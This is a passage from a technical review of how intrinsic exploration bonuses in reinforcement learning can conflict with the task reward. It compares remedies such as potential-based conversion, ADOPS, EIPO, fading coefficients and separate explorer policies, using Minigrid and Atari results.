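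The delay also determines how much bonus reward remains to be subtracted at any moment. With PBIM, this is every bonus of the episode so far, scaled up to offset discounting. With D = 10, it is at most the last ten bonuses, or about 0.2 in total when α = 0.02. The amount depends on where the agent has been, so a critic without memory can only estimate its average. The recurrent layer in Forbes and colleagues' network could in principle keep track of it, but a short delay leaves less to track.

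### Converted bonuses in DoorKey

Forbes and colleagues' GRM agents with a ten-step delay took about 37 steps per episode in all three of their DoorKey settings, while the plain-bonus agents took about 60 at the higher discount factor. The other conversions were less reliable. The table gives average steps per episode at the end of training.

| Conversion | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
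|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | 37.1 | 635.9 (not learned) | 634.7 (not learned) |
| GRM with D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GRM with D = 1, not normalised | 36.2 | 634.5 (not learned) | 35.7 |

Each figure probably comes from a single trained agent, so small differences mean little. But three of these agents almost never reached the goal, even though their bonuses provably left the best policies unchanged.

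The final penalty could explain why PBIM failed without normalisation. Suppose an agent at α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995 first finds the goal after 400 steps spread evenly over 30 tiles. By the formula, its penalty on the last step is about 9, while the reward for the goal is 1. The agent therefore receives about −8 for its first success, which would hardly encourage it to return. However, the same calculation gives a penalty of about 13 at α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, where the agent did learn. The no-bonus agent also failed at γ = 0.995, so the penalty may not be the main cause.

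With normalisation, the PBIM agents learned in every setting. At the higher discount factor, they settled at an average of about 52 steps after 1.67 million and 1.26 million training steps. The plain-bonus agents took more training to settle, and their averages were longer. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the PBIM agents remained slower than the GRM agents because PBIM can make it so hard to learn that the bonus is worthless that the agent doesn't reach the best policy in reasonable time.

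The results for D = 1 are harder to explain. Without normalisation, the agent failed at α = 0.02 but produced the shortest episodes at α = 0.025, after 5.86 million training steps. Forbes and colleagues point out that when the bonus hardly changes from one step to the next, F_t − F_(t−1)/γ is slightly negative, and more so where the bonus is high. The agent therefore has a small incentive to avoid unexplored areas. They think a larger α helped by making the signal stronger. But α multiplies both F_t and F_(t−1)/γ, and increasing both by a quarter seems a weak reason for such a large difference, which chance could explain just as well.

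At α = 0.005, one of the two D = 1 agents needed 5.39 million training steps, compared with 2.95 million for the agent without a bonus. The paper's results list the slower D = 1 agent as the one without normalisation, but its discussion explains why the normalised agent was slower. One of these must be wrong, so the explanation is hard to trust.

A delay of ten steps without normalisation worked well in DoorKey, where agents learned in 1.0 to 1.2 million training steps in all three settings. In the short version of Cliff Walking, with an RND bonus, the same conversion did worst in the final tests, while both versions with D = 1 consistently found the shortest route. Forbes and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing a matching function. Someone who converts a bonus may worry less about β but has to choose a delay and decide whether to normalise.

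### Correcting the bonus only where it misleads

GRM cancels helpful bonuses along with harmful ones. A bonus that duplicated the task reward would double the reward for success without changing the best policies, but GRM would still cancel it. Forbes and colleagues designed Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) to preserve such bonuses. ADOPS changes a bonus only if it would make a worse action look better or a better action look worse.

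It uses the estimates of two critics. For the action the agent has just taken, let Q_E and Q_I be its extrinsic and intrinsic values. Let V_E and V_I be the average values in that state under the current policy. ADOPS first calculates how far the action falls short of the average once both rewards count:

gap = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + Q_I).

It then adds a correction to the bonus:

- if Q_E < V_E, the correction is the smaller of 0 and gap − ε;
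- if Q_E ≥ V_E, the correction is the larger of 0 and gap.

Here ε is a tiny positive number, 10⁻⁷ in the experiments. Take the earlier example, where moving forward has an extrinsic value of 0.90 and an intrinsic value of 0, while a useless toggle has 0.89 and 0.03. If the agent takes each action half the time, ADOPS lowers the bonus for toggling by slightly more than 0.01 and raises the bonus for moving forward by 0.01. The extrinsic and intrinsic values then sum to 0.91 − ε for toggling and 0.91 for moving forward.

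The correction restores the right order, but by a margin far smaller than any ordinary error in the critics. Moving forward is better for the task by 0.01, yet after the correction the agent prefers it by only 10⁻⁷.

An agent that always toggles is a harder case. Its average values are those of toggling, so ADOPS leaves the toggle's bonus alone and raises moving forward to the same sum of 0.92. The agent now gains nothing by changing its behaviour, but once it does, toggling becomes worse by ε. The proof by Forbes and colleagues needs to assume that training won't settle on a policy if changing one action loses nothing at first and is strictly better afterwards. Here, the agent's only reason to change is again a difference of 10⁻⁷.

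ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end, and it allows the bonus to depend on future actions. However, the proof that it preserves the best policy requires accurate value estimates. Before an agent's first success, the extrinsic critic's estimates contain no information about the task, so ADOPS may correct the bonus in the wrong direction.

### ADOPS in Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues argue that the earlier conversions are unsuitable for hard exploration problems with long episodes. They tested this in Montezuma's Revenge with PPO and an RND bonus. Episodes there can last 4,500 steps, so with an intrinsic discount factor of 0.99, the final PBIM penalty can be about 10¹⁹ times as large as an early bonus. The PBIM agents almost immediately learned to stand still with probability 1 and never scored a point. Forbes and colleagues ran each version of PBIM only once, but they saw penalties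 of this size in the training data, which makes it convincing that the penalties caused the failure.

GRM also did badly, and growth in the subtracted amount can't explain why. Short delays did best in trial runs, so Forbes and colleagues subtracted each bonus one step later (D = 1), which makes the subtracted amount only 1% larger than the bonus. Over ten runs of each version, the GRM agents still scored significantly less than agents with the plain RND bonus. Agents in this game depend heavily on the bonus, and it may guide them too weakly when it is subtracted a step later.

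Forbes and colleagues trained 20 agents with each of three versions of the method: ADOPS, ADOPES, which phases in the correction over training, and ADOPES with half the usual bonus coefficient. All three scored higher on average than the plain-bonus agents and clearly higher than agents using earlier optimality-preserving methods. But the paper reports a significant advantage over the plain bonus only for ADOPES, with p = 0.038. Correcting for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017, so the evidence that ADOPS improves on the plain bonus is modest.

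The experiment also can't show whether the agents came close to the best policy, because nobody knows that policy's return in this game. Forbes and colleagues didn't test ADOPS in a gridworld, where they could have compared its agents with an exact shortest path. Minigrid's shorter episodes cause fewer problems for GRM, so ADOPS might have less of an advantage there.

### Potentials based on what the agent has learned

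Lidayan and colleagues object to PBIM for a different reason. PBIM takes back the whole bonus when an episode ends, as if what the agent learned had no value afterwards. But an agent that has discovered a new room still knows about it in the next episode. They propose Bayes-adaptive potential functions, which assign a potential φ(h) to the entire training history h instead of the current state. The agent receives γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1)) at each step.

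If φ measures how much the agent has discovered, a policy that discovers something new earns a bonus that isn't subtracted at the end of the episode. The best policy for the summed reward can therefore differ for a while from the best policy for the task. The difference fades if φ never falls and has an upper limit.

The theorem is stronger when a training procedure is learning how to explore, as in the experiment with two slot machines and ten pulls. In this setting, any potential based on the history leaves the best exploration strategy unchanged. When Lidayan and colleagues used the number of pulls on whichever machine paid out first as a potential rather than as a plain bonus, the procedure learned a good strategy sooner than without a bonus and still reached the best possible result.

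A bonus that can't change the best policy may still not help agents learn. When Lidayan and colleagues used the car's distance from the bottom of the valley in Mountain Car as an ordinary potential, their agents no longer avoided the flag, but they learned no faster than agents without a bonus. The researchers suggest this is because the car loses reward whenever it rolls back, which it has to do to build up speed. They then used the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, smoothed over time. That distance doesn't fall when the car rolls back, and the agents learned to reach the flag sooner.

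### Rewriting curiosity for the noisy TV

A prediction-error bonus can fall, so it can't serve directly as a potential that never falls. Lidayan and colleagues divide curiosity into two potentials. The first, Φ(s), is an ordinary potential equal to a fixed model's error in predicting the features of state s. The second, φ(h), is the best accuracy the forward model has achieved so far on a fixed set of test transitions. Training may occasionally replace the fixed model and the test set between episodes, but never during one.

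An agent can't get much reward from a noisy TV under either part. Suppose the fixed model's error is 1 at the screen and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. The agent receives 0.99 for arriving, −0.01 for each step it stays, and −1 for leaving. After discounting, these rewards sum to zero however long the visit lasts. The accuracy part rewards the agent when the forward model gets better at predicting the test transitions, and watching random images can't keep improving those predictions.

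This design needs care in Minigrid, where episodes differ in length. If the best accuracy has levelled off at 0.9, the accuracy part of the reward is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 on every step. Over a long episode, this adds up to nearly −0.9 after discounting. In RedBlueDoors, an agent could avoid most of this penalty by opening the blue door first, which ends the episode in failure. The training procedure could remove this incentive by also applying the penalty for the remaining steps whenever an episode ends early.

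### How training code can undo the guarantee

Bahrpeyma asks which guarantees still hold in modern training systems, which often rescale rewards, reuse old experience and learn from their own value estimates. These practices can easily break the guarantees of PBIM and GRM because both methods depend on exact cancellation.

Rescaling is harmless if the code rescales the bonus before converting it, because the later deduction then matches the bonus the agent received. In the opposite order, the code might divide a bonus by 1 when the agent earns it and divide the deduction by 1.25 later, so the agent would keep a fifth of the bonus. Clipping does more damage. If the code limited every reward to between −1 and 1, a PBIM deduction of 9 would become a deduction of 1, and the agent would keep most of its bonuses.

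The conversion also has to use the same discount factor as the critic that values the bonus. If the conversion uses 0.99 while the critic uses 0.995, a first-step bonus of 1 still leads to a penalty of 615 at step 640, but the critic values that penalty at about −25 instead of −1. GRM with a delay of ten steps is much less sensitive to this mismatch, because the discounted penalty would exceed the bonus by only about 5%.

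One can check for all these errors by recording the intrinsic rewards that PPO actually receives and adding them up over each episode, discounted by the critic's discount factor. For PBIM and GRM, the total should be zero apart from rounding error.

Bahrpeyma notes that, in algorithms that reuse stored experience, the cancellation fails if the code updates the potential of the state the agent reached but keeps the old potential of the state it left. PPO avoids this by learning only from recent experience.

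Even when the bonuses cancel perfectly, the theorems don't cover how an agent learns. Bahrpeyma points out that the proofs don't address the effect of a bonus that changes during training, which gives the critic a moving target. The critic may also credit an action with its bonus but miss the later deduction that cancels it, so the agent can keep making detours that gain it nothing overall.

In seven of twelve comparisons in Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' Minigrid experiments, agents with a GRM-converted bonus diverged more from the no-bonus baseline policy than agents with the plain bonus did. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the baseline may be far from the best policy. But three of ten agents with the converted count bonus also failed to reach a near-optimal policy on RedBlueDoors.

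## Does reducing, scheduling or separating the intrinsic reward solve the problem?

The other remedies keep the bonus formula but change how much the bonus counts, how long it lasts, or which policy learns from it. Each can reduce the conflict with the task but depends on something that is hard to know before the agent has solved the level.

### Choosing one coefficient

The simplest remedy is to find a value of β that is large enough to help and too small to distract. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues picked the following values by hand for their Minigrid agents:

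| Level | Count | Count, converted by GRM | ICM | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| DoorKey 16×16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Empty 16×16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| FourRooms | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |
| RedBlueDoors | 1 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

The converted entropy and ICM bonuses used the same coefficients as the plain ones. Across levels, the chosen coefficient varies by a factor of 100 for counts, 1,000 for entropy and 100,000 for ICM. Even the same task can need a different coefficient on a larger board. For the count bonus, the coefficient tuned on the small DoorKey, where training takes little compute, is 100 times the one Villalobos-Arias and colleagues chose for the large DoorKey.

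The table doesn't show how the rejected values performed, so some of them may have worked nearly as well. Kayal and colleagues' count agents did well on four levels with a single coefficient of 0.005. But a researcher can't know in advance whether one coefficient will suit a bonus on several levels, and trying all 13 candidate values with ten runs each would take 130 training runs for one bonus on one level.

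Results in Atari games are also sensitive to the bonus coefficient. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tested several coefficients for an RND bonus in a selection of games, and none improved the results consistently. Making the bonus about as large as the game's own reward helped a lot in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*.

A smaller coefficient may also fail to stop an agent from exploiting a bonus. In one of Metoyer's DoorKey settings, seven of ten agents kept repeating rewarded events such as picking up the key. Halving the coefficient reduced this to three of ten, although Metoyer had predicted none or one. In a later round with coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2, 27 of 60 agents kept repeating rewarded events when the code normalised PPO's advantage estimates, compared with none of 60 without normalisation.

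But switching normalisation off doesn't always work. Among Metoyer's agents trained without a bonus, 11 of 20 learned the level when normalisation was on, and none did when it was off. When Metoyer gave a fixed bonus for every key pick-up, with no upper limit, all 20 agents exploited it even with normalisation off, picking up the key about 297 times per episode.

### Removing the bonus on a schedule

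If the agent needs the bonus only to find the goal, the training procedure can remove it afterwards. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues proposed in 2022, multiplies the bonus by a factor ζ that starts at 1. Forbes and colleagues give the rule for episode n as

ζ_n = ζ_(n−1) − 1/C,

until ζ reaches zero after about C episodes. From then on the agent learns from extrinsic reward alone, so the best policy is again the best policy for the task. Whether the agent reaches that policy depends on how much training is left.

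This makes C hard to choose. In the 16×16 DoorKey, Kayal and colleagues' count agents first found the goal after about 496,000 frames on average. If the bonus ended after 400,000 frames, a typical agent would lose it before its first success and have to continue without it, which is much slower on this level. If the bonus lasted for 39 million of the 40 million frames, the agent would have only the last million to unlearn any detours. The time of first success also varies between runs, so the same C can be too short for one agent and too long for another.

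A linear schedule reduces the second problem because the bonus stops being harmful before it reaches zero. With Forbes and colleagues' episodic count bonus at α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, waiting next to the goal is worthwhile only while ζ is above a half. Once ζ is below a quarter, the bonus for even a first visit to a tile near the goal is smaller than the loss from a wasted step there. The agent therefore has the last quarter of the schedule, and the time after it, to learn a direct route near the goal. But the incentive to explore has weakened by the same amount.

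If the schedule for reducing the bonus counts episodes, the number of steps the bonus lasts depends on episode length. In the 8×8 DoorKey, 1,000 episodes last 640,000 steps for an agent that always fails and about 37,000 for a good one. This is useful because the struggling agent keeps its bonus longer. In RedBlueDoors, however, opening the blue door first ends the episode early, so an agent that keeps making this mistake can reach the end of the schedule in few steps.

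One could instead start reducing the bonus once the agent reaches the goal in, say, 90% of test episodes. That would keep the bonus from ending before the first success, but the threshold would still be a guess. Neither PIES nor the schedules below work this way.

### Fading weights in Minigrid

Andres and colleagues compared a fixed intrinsic reward coefficient with two that decrease during training. The first decreases along an S-shaped curve over the planned length of training. With their settings, it falls to about 70% of its initial value halfway through, 9% after three-quarters and 1% at the end.

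The second adapts to the agent. After each round of data collection, it multiplies the initial coefficient by

min(intrinsic return in this round / average intrinsic return in earlier rounds, 1).

If the agent has just collected half its average bonus, the coefficient is halved too, so the bonus fades faster as the agent runs out of new things to see. In one version, the average covers only the last 1,000 rounds, or about 2 million frames.

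They tested three MultiRoom levels, a KeyCorridor level in which the agent must find a key to reach a ball, and an ObstructedMaze level in which boxes hide the keys. The initial coefficients, 0.005 for counts and 0.05 for RND and RIDE, came from a search on the first MultiRoom level. The table shows how many million frames the agents needed to reach the best possible average return. A dash means the agents didn't reach it within 30 million frames, or 50 million in ObstructedMaze.

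| Bonus | Coefficient | 7 rooms, size 4 | 10 rooms, size 4 | 7 rooms, size 8 | KeyCorridor | ObstructedMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Fixed | 0.93 | 1.87 | – | – | – |
| Count | Scheduled | 0.96 | 2.27 | – | 22.91 | – |
| Count | Adaptive, last 1,000 rounds | 1.03 | 1.81 | 23.63 | – | – |
| RND | Fixed | 3.83 | 7.84 | – | 10.83 | – |
| RND | Scheduled | 4.04 | 6.02 | – | 9.24 | – |
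| RND | Adaptive, last 1,000 rounds | 3.62 | 3.59 | – | 7.47 | – |
| RIDE | Fixed | 2.49 | 2.27 | 4.00 | 6.63 | 30.88 |
| RIDE | Scheduled | 5.20 | 5.01 | 3.73 | 6.42 | 29.27 |
| RIDE | Adaptive, last 1,000 rounds | 2.54 | 1.60 | 3.88 | 4.70 | 28.00 |

Andres and colleagues conclude that a fixed coefficient may not be the most efficient choice and that adaptive fading is the most promising, although it needs a well-chosen averaging window. When the window covered all earlier rounds, the RIDE agents failed on the seven larger rooms. The researchers suspect that very large bonuses early in training had raised the average, which reduced the coefficient too much.

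Each entry has only three runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The scheduled RIDE agents took twice as long on the first level as those with a fixed coefficient. But if the schedule covered 20 million frames, their coefficient had fallen by only about 5% by the time they finished, which can hardly explain the delay. The count agents with a fixed coefficient solved the seven larger rooms in two of their three runs, so that dash is due to a single run.

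The table is also better evidence about speed than about a changed optimum. RIDE agents with a fixed coefficient reached the best average return on all five levels, so a fading coefficient had no lasting loss to repair. Changing the form of the bonus made a bigger difference. When Andres and colleagues kept the coefficient fixed but scaled the count bonus down for repeat visits within an episode, the agents solved the seven larger rooms in 2.77 million frames and KeyCorridor in 3.99 million. They also solved ObstructedMaze, which no count agent solved with any of the fading coefficients.

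### EIPO: adjusting the weight by comparing two policies

A schedule reduces the bonus whether or not the bonus is harmful. Chen and colleagues' Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) is instead designed to measure the harm during training. Its objective is to find the policy with the highest sum of extrinsic and intrinsic return among those that earn as much extrinsic return as the best policy for the task.

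Nobody knows the best possible extrinsic return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy to stand in for it. The *task policy* learns to maximise extrinsic reward. The *mixed policy* learns from

(1 + w) × extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward,

where w is at least zero and sets how strictly EIPO enforces the constraint. Raising w has the same effect on the ranking of policies as dividing the bonus by 1 + w, so at w = 9 the bonus counts a tenth as much as it does at w = 0.

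Training alternates between the two policies:

1. The mixed policy plays, and the task policy learns from the experience it gathers.
2. When this stops bringing improvement, the policies swap roles. The task policy plays, and the mixed policy learns from its experience.
3. When the second stage also stops bringing improvement, EIPO estimates how much extrinsic return each policy earns. If the mixed policy earns less, w rises and the bonus counts for less. If the mixed policy earns more, w falls.

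Chen and colleagues found that switching after every update worked worse, perhaps because neither policy had trained for long enough.

A small maze illustrates EIPO. The agent sees a 5×5 area and gets a task reward of 1 for every step it spends at a spot at the top. In a corridor at the bottom, red dots appear in new places each episode and keep producing an RND bonus. Over five runs, agents trained on the sum of the two rewards did worse than agents trained without the bonus, because the dots distracted them. The EIPO agents did best. Their w fell for roughly the first half-million steps and rose after about a million, once they had found the task reward.

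The maze resembles Minigrid, but it doesn't test the incentive never to finish, because reaching the rewarding spot doesn't end the episode.

Chen and colleagues then compared agents in 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, and estimated how likely one method is to beat another on a given game. Plain RND beat the no-bonus agent with a probability of 0.49, so the bonus helped about as often as it hurt. For EIPO with an RND bonus, the probability was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.67. EIPO also beat a version of RND whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59. In some games w fell late in training, when a schedule would have been removing the bonus.

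In the games where RND is most useful, EIPO did about as well as RND with normalised task rewards. EIPO's gains were less consistent when the bonus came from ICM. Chen and colleagues used the same initial w and step size for both bonuses, and suggest that ICM may need different values.

Forbes and colleagues object that EIPO doesn't guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same and that it needs extra networks and computation. If EIPO could enforce its constraint exactly, the mixed policy would always be optimal for the task. In practice, EIPO compares the mixed policy with whatever the task policy has learned so far. Suppose both policies open the red door in RedBlueDoors and then leave the blue one closed. Their extrinsic returns are both zero, so the constraint appears to hold and the comparison gives no signal to change w. The same is true on any level before the first success.

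### A separate weight for each state

EIPO uses the same weight in every state, but exploring may be useful in some rooms but pointless in others. In *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) train a small network to give each state its own weight, between 0.1 and 2. They train it to make the weighted bonus correlate with the extrinsic return that follows. They tested this method, ACWI, with an ICM bonus on five Minigrid levels, with five runs on each.

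Nguyen and Nguyen report learning curves in which ACWI learns faster early on and varies less between runs than fixed coefficients from 0.1 to 2 on DoorKey, RedBlueDoors, UnlockPickup and KeyCorridor. ACWI had no clear advantage on the 16×16 Empty level. They argue that the agent rarely saw a reward there, so the network had no correlation to learn from. This explanation is surprising because Kayal and colleagues' baseline found the goal in Empty after about 15,000 frames. The level may instead leave little for a better weight to improve.

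The comparison may also be uneven. ACWI multiplies its learned weights by a global coefficient of 0.001, which Nguyen and Nguyen set by hand. If the fixed-coefficient agents didn't have this factor, even their smallest bonus was 50 times ACWI's largest possible bonus, and some of ACWI's advantage could come from this difference in size.

A bonus that small could rarely change which policy is best. Even at the maximum weight, a step's prediction error would have to be five standard deviations above the average for the bonus to reach 0.01, which is roughly the return an agent loses by wasting one step next to the goal at γ = 0.99. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether ACWI would correct a bonus that did conflict with the task.

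The correlation could even make such a conflict worse. Nguyen and Nguyen want the bonus to count more during the search for the key and less once the door is open. But in a successful episode, the remaining discounted return is highest just before the goal, so rewarding weights for correlating with it favours a large weight there, where the least is left to discover. In their DoorKey and RedBlueDoors runs, most weights fell to the minimum by the end. The correlation can't explain that by itself, because scaling all the weights equally leaves the correlation unchanged.

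Any automatically adjusted weight also has to change at a suitable speed. Bahrpeyma writes that the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable learning remains is unresolved.

### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

If one policy explores and another learns only from the extrinsic reward, the bonus can't change which behavior is best for the second policy. The explorer can keep its bonus throughout training because only the task policy has to perform well in the end. In 2020, Huang and Ontañón proposed Action Guidance, which trains separate policies for the shaped reward and the real one, and tested it in MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game. According to Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, Action Guidance requires a learning method that can use data from another policy.

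PPO is poorly suited to training a task policy on data gathered by a separate explorer. Suppose that on the tile before the goal, the explorer moves forward 20% of the time, and the task policy should learn to do so 90% of the time. With its usual clipping, PPO stops reinforcing an action once its probability is 1.2 times what it was in the policy that gathered the data, here 24%. An agent that gathers its own data starts the next update from 24% and could reach 90% in about nine updates. If the explorer gathers all the data, the limit is calculated from 20% at every update, and the task policy stays near 24%.

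Without clipping, one can correct for the difference by weighting each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, which is 4.5 in this example. Over ten such steps, the weights multiply to about 3.4 million, so a few episodes can dominate an update. Methods such as Q-learning avoid these ratios by learning the value of each action separately, but they may misjudge actions that the explorer rarely takes.

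EIPO avoids the problem by keeping its two policies similar and alternating which one plays. Chen and colleagues also adapted a 2021 method by Schäfer and colleagues for decoupling exploration from exploitation. Their version keeps the two policies close but doesn't require them to earn the same extrinsic return. On games where exploration is hard, it scored an average of 1.54, normalised by the no-bonus agent's results, compared with 427 for RND with normalised task rewards. The decoupled agents lost nearly all the benefit of the bonus, though the original method might have done better.

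In Minigrid, Andres and colleagues tested a related idea from Never Give Up, in which several agents share one network but have different intrinsic reward coefficients, so that some explore more and others concentrate on the task. Compared with a fixed coefficient, this helped RND on three of the five levels. In KeyCorridor, it reduced the frames needed from 10.83 million to 8.12 million. The count and RIDE agents took longer on every level they solved, and the RIDE agents no longer solved the seven larger rooms.

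Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, separate exploration from policy training more completely. They explore with a tree search guided by uncertainty, without training a policy, and then train a policy on the routes the search finds. They report that the search explores about ten times as efficiently as standard intrinsic-reward methods, and that the resulting policies set new records in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Venture*. They tested Atari games rather than Minigrid. In Minigrid, the search would also have to handle a new layout in every episode, since a route that works in one DoorKey layout may fail in the next.

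### What each remedy needs to know in advance

| Remedy | What someone has to know or choose beforehand | What happens if the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | A coefficient for each bonus and level | The bonus distracts the agent or is too weak to help |
| Scheduling | When the agent will find the goal, and how long it needs to unlearn detours | The bonus ends too early or too late |
| Automatic weighting | An initial weight and how fast it may change | The weight is a guess until the first success, and may then adapt badly |
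| Separation | How the task policy can learn from the explorer's data | The task policy learns slowly or badly, even after the explorer has found the goal |

A few runs without a bonus can provide some of this information. In FourRooms, Kayal and colleagues' baseline collected its third reward after 150,000 frames on average. A bonus that fades over the first million frames would leave 39 million of their 40 million frames for unlearning detours, and the level may not need a bonus at all. In the 16×16 DoorKey, the baseline took 3.2 million frames to collect three rewards, so the same schedule might be too short. Even the agents with a count-based bonus needed 783,000 frames, and by then a bonus that faded linearly over a million frames would have fallen to about a fifth of its original size.
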